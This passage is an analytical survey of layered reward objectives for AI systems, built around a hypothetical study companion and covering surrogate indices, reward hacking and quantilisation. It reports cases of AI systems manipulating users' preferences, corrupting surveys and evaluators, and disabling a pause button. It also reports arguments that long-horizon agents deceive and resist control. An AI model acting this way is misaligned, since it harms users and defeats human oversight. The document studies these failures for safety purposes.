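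Peter Vamplew and others who work on reinforcement learning with several objectives argue against combining the objectives into one number in advance. They say that some preferences, such as a floor for every student, don't fit a weighted sum, and that designers often don't know the right weights beforehand or change their minds. If designers keep the objectives separate, they can see the trade-offs among the efficient options before choosing one.

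Separate scores also make problems easier to spot. If satisfaction rises from 65 to 85 while progress falls from 65 to 45, an equally weighted average stays at 65. The company has to look at the two scores separately to notice that its students are learning less.

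## What theory says about adding time horizons

A designer can add time horizons to an objective by summing one metric over several periods, such as the first month, the first six months and the first three years, or by giving each period its own metric, as the study companion does with satisfaction, progress and life satisfaction. Summing one metric only gives some times more weight than others, which can lead a company to abandon its own plans. Separate metrics can bring in new information, but the later results don't exist yet when the system has to act, so early data must stand in for them. Under either design, a system that plans further ahead has more to gain from changing the people and instruments that will score it later.

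### One metric over nested periods

Suppose the study companion's only metric is the number of topics that students master each month. The company calculates totals for month 1, months 1 to 6 and months 1 to 36, and adds them with equal weights. Month 1 appears in all three totals, months 2 to 6 in two, and months 7 to 36 in one. The objective is therefore

3 × (month 1) + 2 × (months 2 to 6) + 1 × (months 7 to 36)

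If totals over 1, 6 and 36 months have weights a, b and c, then month 1 has weight a + b + c, months 2 to 6 have weight b + c, and months 7 to 36 have weight c. Nothing after month 36 counts. The three totals are therefore one objective with a stepped discount, in which the weight on results drops after months 1, 6 and 36 rather than gradually.

The weights fall much more steeply if the company averages each period instead of totalling it, as it probably would with satisfaction ratings. Month 1 is all of the first average, a sixth of the second and a thirty-sixth of the third. Adding the three averages gives month 1 a relative weight of 43, months 2 to 6 a weight of 7 each, and later months a weight of 1 each. A company that thought it was treating the three horizons equally would let one extra point in month 1 make up for 43 lost points in month 20.

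As with retention, layers of this kind reveal nothing that the metric itself misses.

The steps can also reverse a company's choices. Suppose it is choosing between a revision course, which would add 5 topics in 12 months, and a foundations course, which would add 8 topics in 13 months. Both benefits count once, so foundations wins by 8 to 5. Six months later, the benefits are 6 and 7 months away. The benefit of revision has entered the six-month period and counts twice, while the benefit of foundations still counts once, so revision wins by 10 to 8. If the company has spent those six months preparing the foundations course, it has wasted the work.

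The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of inconsistent planning in the 1950s. When the weight on a result depends on how far away it is, planners stick to their plans in general only if the weight falls by the same proportion each month. At 10% a month, for example, 8 topics a month later are worth 7.2 topics now, which beats 5 from any distance. But at that rate month 36 counts only 2.5% as much as month 1, compared with 70% at 1% a month. Both rates keep plans consistent, but neither divides time into layers.

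According to Strotz, planners who know they will change their minds can either bind themselves in advance or choose only plans that they will later want to carry out. The company could bind itself by fixing the three periods to the companion's launch date, so that each calendar month keeps its weight. But by month 35 the objective would cover only two more months. Alternatively, the company could choose revision from the start, because it can foresee that it would drop foundations.

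Unlike a sum, a floor on early results affects the choice only when those results would otherwise fall short, and it then acts like extra weight on the early months. Suppose the company maximises the 36-month total but requires at least 30 topics in the first six months. If its other courses provide 30, the floor makes no difference, and foundations wins by 8 to 5. If they provide only 27, foundations misses the floor and revision meets it with 32.

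Reversals can still happen if the six-month period moves. The company might choose foundations while both benefits are far away, then switch to revision once the period includes month 6 and students risk falling below the minimum. But this happens only when early results are poor, and in that case the company arguably should change its plans.

Floors also limit how far later gains can outweigh early losses. In the sum, losing 9 topics in month 1 subtracts 27 points, and gaining one topic in each of months 7 to 36 adds 30. The company would therefore accept a bad first month in exchange for a small, distant and perhaps uncertain gain. A floor on month 1 could prevent that.

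### When the long-term index is a prediction

Using a different metric for each period makes sense because the things people value take different lengths of time to show. As Stray and colleagues observe, entertaining content may satisfy a short-term need while informative content brings longer-term benefits. But the company can't wait three years to ask about life satisfaction, so its long-term index has to be a prediction.

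The prediction may add nothing. Suppose the company predicts life satisfaction as 20 + 0.3 × satisfaction + 0.2 × progress. It then uses the earlier weighted sum, with 0.6 on satisfaction and 0.2 on each of the other indices:

0.6 × satisfaction + 0.2 × progress + 0.2 × (20 + 0.3 × satisfaction + 0.2 × progress)
= 0.66 × satisfaction + 0.24 × progress + 4

The long-term index has disappeared, leaving the company with two metrics and slightly different weights. The weight on satisfaction has gone up, even though life satisfaction was supposed to limit its influence. Progress takes six months to measure, so the company might have to predict that too. If it predicts both life satisfaction and progress from first-month ratings, the three horizons reduce to one. Any error in the ratings then affects every index, so combining the indices helps little.

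A prediction can still be useful by drawing on early data that the other indices leave out, such as how students do on a test taken without the companion. It can also replace guessed weights with weights estimated from earlier students' outcomes.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for predicting long-term outcomes from early results, and the conditions under which it works. The method needs two datasets. One comes from a trial that records who received a treatment and participants' early results, but ends before the long-term outcome. The other records people's early results and long-term outcomes, but not whether they received the treatment.

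The researcher uses the second dataset to learn how to predict the long-term outcome from the early results. This prediction is called the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the trial and compares the treatment group's average with the control group's.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying each early effect by a weight and adding the results. Suppose that, among past students, each extra point on an unaided test goes with 0.3 extra points of life satisfaction three years later, and each extra point of early satisfaction goes with 0.1 extra points. In a trial, a new version of the companion raises test scores by 4 points and lowers satisfaction by 2. The estimated long-term effect is 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 1 point.

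The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Treated and untreated people in the trial are comparable, after adjusting for what researchers knew about them beforehand. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Once one knows a person's early results and background, knowing whether they received the treatment gives no further information about their long-term outcome.
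- **Comparability.** People with the same early results and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold. To test surrogacy, for example, a researcher needs data on the treatment, the early results and the long-term outcome for the same people.

They do argue that using several early metrics makes surrogacy more plausible. An educational programme might raise wages through mathematical, language and social skills, and a prediction based on mathematics alone would miss the other two routes. They also consider an advertiser that learns from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases. If it then tries a clickbait advert, clicks rise without more interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website would probably reduce the prediction error, because someone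 tricked into clicking is likely to leave quickly. This is a good argument for layered objectives, as long as the early metrics cover different routes to the long-term outcome.

Their analysis of errors is less encouraging for training. Where comparability fails, the bias depends on how much the relationship between early and late results differs between the datasets and how strongly the treatment moves the early results. In the study-companion example, suppose each test point is worth 0.2 points of life satisfaction for users of the new version, not 0.3. If the new version raises test scores by 4 points, the estimate is 0.4 points too high. If training pushed scores up by 40 points, it would be 4 points too high. Training is meant to move the early metrics as far as possible, so the same flaw in the prediction produces a larger error.

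### A check against nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

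The researchers then set aside the long-term results for Riverside. They built a surrogate index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites, using early employment, earnings and welfare receipt along with background characteristics. The table compares the index's estimates with the programme's average effect on employment up to the same date.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate-index estimate (points) |
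|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result. The average effect over those quarters was nearly twice the nine-year result, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that practitioners call such an average an "autosurrogate" and sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor. In Riverside, the right factor would have been about 1.3 after one quarter and 0.55 after six, but nobody could have worked out either number from the early effects alone.

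The index performed poorly with too little data, and its standard error did not reflect this. After one quarter, the estimated effect was 1.1 points, with a standard error of only 0.3. A standard error measures chance variation in the sample and does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could test those assumptions. With one quarter of data, the early results left 5.2 points of the programme's effect unexplained, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the unexplained effect was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because people in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with similar early results and backgrounds. If that gap was about the same for everyone in Riverside, it would cancel out when comparing the treated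 and control groups, which may be why the estimate was still good.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with a change between a fall of 18.6 points and a rise of 12.4. If surrogacy holds but comparability may not, the range is from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4.

The test was also easier than the one the study companion would face. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which alone contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index was partly predicting its own inputs. The researchers also mostly used early employment to predict later employment, while the company would have to predict life satisfaction from coursework. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For AI companions, that would require long follow-ups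 of earlier products.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to optimisation because it used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to choose a policy, not just to evaluate one. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. By contrast, choosing the policy on one to six months of revenue didn't detectably improve on the status quo. This is encouraging for using a surrogate index in selection, but less so for using one in training.

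### When a good surrogate gives the wrong sign

A treatment can improve an early metric that normally correlates with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

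One cause is a hidden factor that affects both the early metric and the outcome. Suppose motivated students practise more and also do better three years later, but extra practice in itself is slightly harmful because it tires them out. Write M for motivation, S for hours of practice and Y for the long-term outcome, with

Y = 2M − 0.5S

Before the Driller arrives, students practise in proportion to their motivation, so S = M and Y = 1.5S. In the company's data, each extra hour of practice goes with a rise of 1.5 in Y. The Driller then adds an hour of practice for everyone. The company predicts that Y will rise by 1.5, but motivation hasn't changed, so Y falls by 0.5.

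In this example, the Driller affects the outcome only through practice, which the company measures. Surrogacy fails anyway because, among students who practise five hours, those with the Driller are less motivated than those without it, so knowing who has the Driller still helps to predict the outcome. Instrumental variables, which shift the early metric and affect the outcome only through it, can help. Random changes in practice time might serve as one. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another approach to hidden factors.

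The paradox can also arise when a treatment has a harmful effect that bypasses the early metric. The standard medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. CAST compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment in an earlier phase. Patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo. The usual explanation is that the drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

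The surrogate in CAST was medically plausible and predicted death in untreated patients, and the drugs improved it. A second measure of the same heartbeats would probably have shown the same improvement. Doctors discovered the harm because the trial counted deaths.

An AI developer that also waits for real outcomes can use forecasts more safely. Anderson and colleagues mention potential-based shaping, which rewards a system for changes in a forecast while still rewarding the final outcome. Suppose the forecast for a conversation starts at 50, rises to 60, falls to 40, and resets to zero at the end. The extra rewards are +10, −20 and −40, which add up to −50, as they would for any other conversation that starts at 50. The forecast therefore gives the system earlier feedback without changing which conversations earn the most overall, even if the forecast is wrong. This protection disappears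 if the developer replaces the real outcome with the forecast. Anderson and colleagues also point out that shaping helps trace an outcome back to particular replies but doesn't help decide which outcome to aim for.

### Changing the people who give the scores

Even if a three-year survey were accurate, the system would have three years to influence the answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose ratings change along with their preferences, beliefs and emotions.

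In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he doesn't want to see them and would rate the first exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore doesn't show Bob the theories, but one that plans three or more steps ahead does.

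Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of models, in which a person can change in one irreversible way and each action has a predictable result. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then causing the change is the best strategy over a long enough horizon. Causing it can mean a large initial loss in score, but that loss matters less when averaged over more steps. A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps to carry out.

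A long horizon gives an AI system the same sort of reason to interfere with the tools that measure it. A study companion with access to the survey system could raise its score by removing unhappy students from the mailing list, and it would gain more from this the longer the score counted. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI agents that plan over the long term have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. A 2024 summary of the same title by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where the lead author worked, explains that a test of whether a system would escape human control may have to give it a chance to do so. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this type.

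That argument applies to systems that plan far ahead, not to people judging long-term effects. Some training methods let people consider distant consequences without having the system optimise over the whole period.

Short horizons also cause problems. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets a higher rating now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, which lowers later ratings. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, and one that looks further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all incentives to influence people.

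Layers can help with both examples if they include a floor. Suppose the system maximises the long-term total but must never let the current month's rating fall below zero. The floor stops it from converting Bob, because the first exposure scores −100, and the long-term total stops it from using clickbait. A stepped sum would not protect Bob. With weights of 3 for month 1 and 2 for months 2 to 6, converting him scores −300 + 200 + 200 = +100 by the third month, so the total becomes positive in the same month as it does without the layers.

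The floor fails when influence is pleasant from the start. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, because that leaves her more satisfied. She enjoys the food, stops worrying and ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Her ratings could be high at one month, six months and three years, so more satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal the problem, though a measure of her health might.

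A company could try to avoid this by choosing which of a person's judgements to count. If it uses their final judgement, as a three-year survey does, the system can shape that judgement. If it uses their initial preferences, the system may keep them from changing their mind even when they have good reason to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some cases. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows how people's preferences will change. They argue that this makes the problem more serious, since it remains even with that knowledge.

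One of the eight allows the system to act only if every version of the person, judging by its own standards, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but in many situations doing nothing is the only option that passes. Avoiding influence altogether would defeat the purpose of education, because a good tutor may change what a student cares about. Under this rule, the study companion could get a bored student interested in mathematics only if the result was also acceptable by the student's original standards.

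## Whether a strong enough optimiser defeats any fixed set of metrics

Even a layered objective with well-chosen metrics and horizons might fail once the system optimising it becomes capable enough. The usual argument for this has four premises:

1. Any fixed list of metrics leaves out something people care about.
2. Some possible situations score well on every metric and are still bad.
3. A more capable system searches more possibilities, so it is more likely to find those situations.
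4. Some of them involve control over the measurements themselves, which can raise all the scores at once.

Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expects machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and ones that are hard to measure, because it can try so many strategies. Trial and error can show which persuasion strategies get Bob to vote for Alice, but not which ones help him decide whether he should, because no quick measurement shows success. Christiano draws the same contrast between improving people's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live good lives.

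Adding metrics doesn't necessarily help, because a single strategy can satisfy several of them. In another of Christiano's examples, law enforcement reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Christiano expects such failures to develop slowly. People really would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

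### How far the premises go

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take as an axiom that every list of metrics is incomplete, which is easy to accept. Their model resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but the designers' real aims also guide the system to some extent. Unmeasured aspects of quality therefore usually get too little effort, though not necessarily none.

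Wang and Huang also argue that coverage falls as systems use more tools, because tools interact. If each tool needs one check and one in five pairs of tools needs another, ten tools need 19 checks and a hundred need 1,090. A company that writes only one check per tool would then have 53% of the checks it needs for ten tools, but 9% for a hundred.

But an incomplete list of metrics may do little damage. Suppose the study companion divides its effort between students' progress, which the company measures, and their confidence, which it doesn't. The company values both equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation determines half of the companion's priorities and the company's real aims determine the rest, progress gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. If the evaluation determines nine-tenths,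 progress gets 99% of the effort and total quality is 23% below the best possible. Students might still be much better off than without the companion.

Bad situations can have good scores, but this doesn't show that an optimiser is likely to produce them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small the error allowed in a proxy for human values, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic to optimise. But the proof uses a specially constructed proxy, which the paper calls "not particularly natural". The most natural proxies that closely match human values would probably be well aligned, so a close match leaves disaster possible without making it likely.

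*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Three indices contain very little of that information. But the paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designers can convey, some proxy leads to better results than today's if they limit the agent's capabilities enough. Neither result establishes where that limit lies for a real product.

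The most serious risk for a layered objective is that the optimiser gains control over the measurements, since the metrics may all depend on the same people or records. Wang and Huang conjecture that systems above some threshold of capability move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it. They offer only a partial formal analysis and don't claim to know where the threshold is.

### Counting false passes

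Suppose the company accepts an action only if it passes three checks, each of which wrongly passes 1% of bad actions. If the errors are independent, a bad action passes all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The expected number of false passes is this probability times the number of bad actions checked.

| Bad candidates searched | Independent errors | One-tenth of errors shared | Fully shared errors |
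|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | about 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 1 million | 10 million |

In the middle column, one bad action in a thousand has some feature, such as great charm, that makes it pass every check. The checks' other errors are independent, and each check still passes 1% of bad actions overall.

Each additional independent check lets the system search 100 times as many candidates for the same expected number of false passes, so six checks would be enough for a trillion candidates. But if even a tenth of each check's errors come from a feature that fools all of them, adding more such checks can't reduce false passes below 1,000 per million candidates.

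The company would also struggle to verify a low false-pass rate. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this rate as a direct measure of how far an evaluation has drifted towards rewarding form over outcome. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below one in a million, the company would need to test about three million known bad actions without any false passes. It could estimate each check's rate from far fewer examples, but multiplying those rates assumes that the checks fail independently.

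A system that learns from its scores can search more efficiently than by trying actions at random. Suppose an action has three parts, each of which affects a different check. If the system sees the result of each check, it can vary one part until that check passes, then move on to the next. This takes about 100 tries per check, or 300 in total, compared with a million for random search. Hiding the separate results would prevent this, but it would also make the intended behaviour slower to learn.

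A false pass does harm only if the system chooses it. Suppose a search finds 1,000 false passes and a million honest actions that also pass. If the system picks at random among them, it picks a false pass about 0.1% of the time. A search ten times as large would find ten times as many of each, so the risk would stay the same.

If the system instead picks the option with the highest score, the result depends on how high honest and dishonest options can score. An honest companion might raise students' average life satisfaction score from 7 to 7.5, while one that influenced their answers might raise it to 10. The system would then choose the dishonest companion, however many honest ones it considered. A larger search may do no harm if honest options can reach the top of the scale, or if the errors in the score are small and light-tailed. So the argument is most convincing when a system maximises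 a score that dishonest actions can raise further than honest ones.

### Dashboards and local standards

In the dialogue *Symbiogenesis vs. Convergent Consequentialism* (2025), Plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discuss for how long metrics could keep more capable AI systems safe. Tang suggests local and regional dashboards that make people's preferences visible and track measures such as "polarization per minute". This would make it harder for AI systems to exploit the gap between what people want and what they get.

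Plex thinks good dashboards could let capability grow much further before things go badly wrong. But the delay might be short, because capability grows exponentially. In the arithmetic above, one more independent check offsets a hundredfold increase in search. If search capacity doubled every six months, that increase would take about 40 months.

That might be long enough to find a more lasting solution, but plex expects handcrafted metrics to fail eventually. AI could harm people in ways they hadn't known were possible while every metric still looked good, which plex compares to a Potemkin village. A truly robust set of metrics would have to come from something like a solution to moral philosophy.

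Tang replies that moral philosophy is hard only when the answer has to apply everywhere, and that a community can work out much more easily what is good for itself. This could help with incomplete lists of metrics, since different communities would notice different omissions, and their members could compare the dashboard with what they see around them.

Plex worries that local successes may add up to a bad overall result. For example, each school's study companion might help its students compete for university places. Every school's dashboard would show progress, while students across the country worked longer hours for the same number of places. Tang's answer is subsidiarity, the principle of settling matters at the lowest level that can handle them, as in the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Communities would resolve such conflicts one level up, but never at the top.

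A regional body would need its own way of noticing overwork, so it would face the same problem of incomplete metrics. Plex finds Tang's approach plausible but doesn't see how moving up the levels prevents all the failures. In a comment after the conversation, plex still expects strong AI agents to require a theory of alignment that works at any level of capability, but counts Tang's approach among the most useful because better coordination could help people find such a theory.

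### Limiting the search

A company could also stop the system from always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) describes. Designers start with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. The system ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top 10% or 1%.

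Taylor proves that choosing at random from the top-scoring 1% of actions increases the expected harm at most a hundredfold, because the top 1% can't contain more than all the harm in the base distribution. For the top 10%, the limit is tenfold. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, a 1% quantiliser picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 choices on average, even if every disaster has an excellent score. Searching more of the same distribution doesn't raise this limit. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten.

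A system told only to reach some minimum score might build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to reach the score. Quantilisation also helps with this problem, because a quantiliser would rarely build a maximiser if doing so was rare enough in the base distribution.

The risks still accumulate, so after 10,000 independent choices the example above allows one expected disaster. MIRI notes that quantilisers perform poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Training a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a discussion of risk-averse AI in research organisation Forethought's newsletter. A developer can approximate one by generating 100 replies and picking at random from the ten highest-scoring, but that means paying for 100 replies to get one.

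The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, which developers might have to learn from examples of human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is risky because, in an unfamiliar situation, a well-designed imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability. If it gives a harmful, high-scoring strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 1% quantiliser could choose that strategy up to 10% of the time.

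Cohen, Bengio and colleagues mainly criticise the KL penalty, which allows even more. Always following that strategy would add only about 10 bits of divergence (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), however harmful it was. They trained an open language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited this weakness. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

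Developers could instead stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the curve as roughly quadratic. On a quadratic curve, optimising 50% past the peak still keeps three-quarters of the maximum gain, so a rough estimate of the peak would be enough. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the "true" score in those experiments came from another reward model. A company that wants to improve students' lives over three years has no such score to watch during training.

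Plex argues that unbounded systems earn more, so companies that limit optimisation lose influence to companies that don't. Tang answers with the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol set a deadline for phasing it out even though alternatives weren't yet economical at scale, which forced companies to develop them. Plex doubts that this approach would work for AI, because nobody has held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance.

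### Target ranges

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues for objectives modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within limits. Under such objectives, both too much and too little count as failures, and a surplus on one measure doesn't make up for a shortfall on another.

The study companion might aim for three to six hours of practice a week and a satisfaction rating between 60 and 80. The Driller's twenty hours would lower its score, and so would a suspiciously perfect rating. A dishonest companion could at best tie with an honest one that met every target.

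The system might still maximise its chance of staying within the ranges. If honest tutoring keeps students within them 95% of the time and controlling the survey does so 99% of the time, the system would control the survey. The company could treat anything above 90% as good enough, but both methods would then qualify, and the system might choose whichever takes less effort. Ranges also don't constrain omitted attributes, and they suit some goals badly, such as limiting the number of students harmed, where the only sensible target is zero.

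### Changing the metrics and checking them harder

The argument applies to a fixed set of metrics, so another option is to keep revising them, as Stray recommends. Christiano agrees that improving proxies and adding restrictions will work "for a while", but he expects the task to become too complex for people to solve by reasoning alone. They would then automate it by trial and error, which needs an easily measured objective of its own, perhaps over a longer timescale. On this account, longer horizons delay the problem without solving it. Wang and Huang describe a smaller version of this problem that already happens. When developers fix one kind of reward hacking, others tend to appear in areas they weren't monitoring.

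Revision works only if people can notice bad outcomes in some way that the system hasn't influenced. A teacher who reads only the Answerer's progress reports probably wouldn't notice that it is doing the students' homework, but might if they talked to the students.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner recommends spending more on evaluation. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they collect, the dolphins may learn to tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before giving the reward. More generally, an evaluation should be harder to fake than to satisfy honestly. Flattering a student is easier than teaching one, so a supervised test with new questions probably meets this standard better than a satisfaction survey.

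Steiner says that such evaluation works, though slowly, when people understand what an AI system is doing, and "fails dramatically" when they don't. In one experiment he mentions, people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, but it fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. Greater capability may reduce the effort needed to fake results, but it may also reduce the effort needed for honest work, so the protection depends on which falls faster.

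Steiner also argues that several models of a person's values can be equally acceptable, and that they disagree mainly in unfamiliar situations. He rejects the idea of one exact set of true values that every proxy is bound to miss. In his view, an AI system should aim for anywhere within the range of acceptable models, which is a much larger target, and avoid situations where the models break down. But bad outcomes are also possible in familiar situations, and a commenter on the post points out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past.

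### Measuring power instead of wellbeing

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest that AI systems should try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The system doesn't estimate which goals people have, partly because preferences change and are hard to infer. This might avoid the problem with Alice's assistant, since soothing her worries about her health wouldn't by itself increase the number of goals she could achieve.

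For each person, the system estimates the probability of achieving each possible goal if the person tried. In the version that Heitzig and Potham tested, it squares these probabilities and adds them up:

power = log₂ (sum of squared probabilities)

Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, gives log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

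The system combines people's power by adding up −2^(−power) across everyone. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, the total drops by 0.5, and another person who starts at 1 bit can't make up for this however much power they gain. The rule gives most weight to the people with the least power, a bit like a worst-of rule. A further adjustment discourages large trade-offs between power now and power later. The system also maximises "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always, partly in case the metric omits important aspects of power.

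Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learnt to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. So the objective can lead to helpful behaviour, but such a simple robot has little opportunity to game it.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other simple situations found some less welcome incentives. A system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, disable a button that would destroy or even pause it, or gain more power than the people it helps. They say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. But this is power as their metric measures it, so the argument is reassuring only if the metric is right.

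Another gap is that a student who can finish any assignment with the Answerer's help might count as powerful while becoming less able to work alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will malfunction, which would give it a reason to reduce such dependence. They also warn that errors in the system's model of the world could lead to "wishful thinking" about what people can do, and they call for independent experts to try to make the approach fail.

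## Training experiments with several rewards at once

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested how aggregation rules behave under optimisation by training language models on two rewards at once, one for correct answers and one for something easier, such as brevity. When they added the rewards together, the models learnt to give short, wrong answers. The worst-of rule and a constraint on brevity usually failed too, but a gate mostly worked.

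### How scores become training steps

Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

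Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. One is correct and scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight answers had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

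When a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between them. If the correct answer earned 0.01 instead of 1, its advantage would still be 2.65.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues analyse a simple model with two rewards, one for correctness and one for brevity. The system can give a useless answer, guess quickly or work carefully. A useless answer earns nothing. A guess earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise only the brevity reward. Careful work also earns both with probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the correctness reward with probability ρ, and otherwise nothing.

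Suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and each reward is worth one point. The expected totals are

guess: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10
careful work: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01

The guess has a slightly higher total because only the brevity reward is certain. Li and colleagues prove that, ignoring random variation between groups, GRPO then makes the probability of guessing approach 1. This holds for any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never lowers the score for an extra success and gives some credit for either reward alone, provided η and ρ are both below 1.

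Guessing has the higher expected score, so an optimiser can be expected to end up there. The theorem also shows that a good starting point doesn't prevent this in the long run. In one calculation, the system starts out working carefully 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Careful work becomes more common at first, but guessing eventually takes over. If the true objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, careful work is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19.

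Guessing is sometimes the better choice, however. With the same true weights and ρ = 0.1, careful work would rarely succeed, and guessing would do slightly better on the true objective. The takeover can also be very slow. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took about a million steps in one calculation, so a real training run might end long before it happened.

The study companion could have the same problem if flattering students reliably raised their satisfaction while good teaching sometimes failed to help them progress. Treating the two indices equally would then favour flattery, even if most of the companion's early replies were good teaching.

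### Correctness plus a second reward

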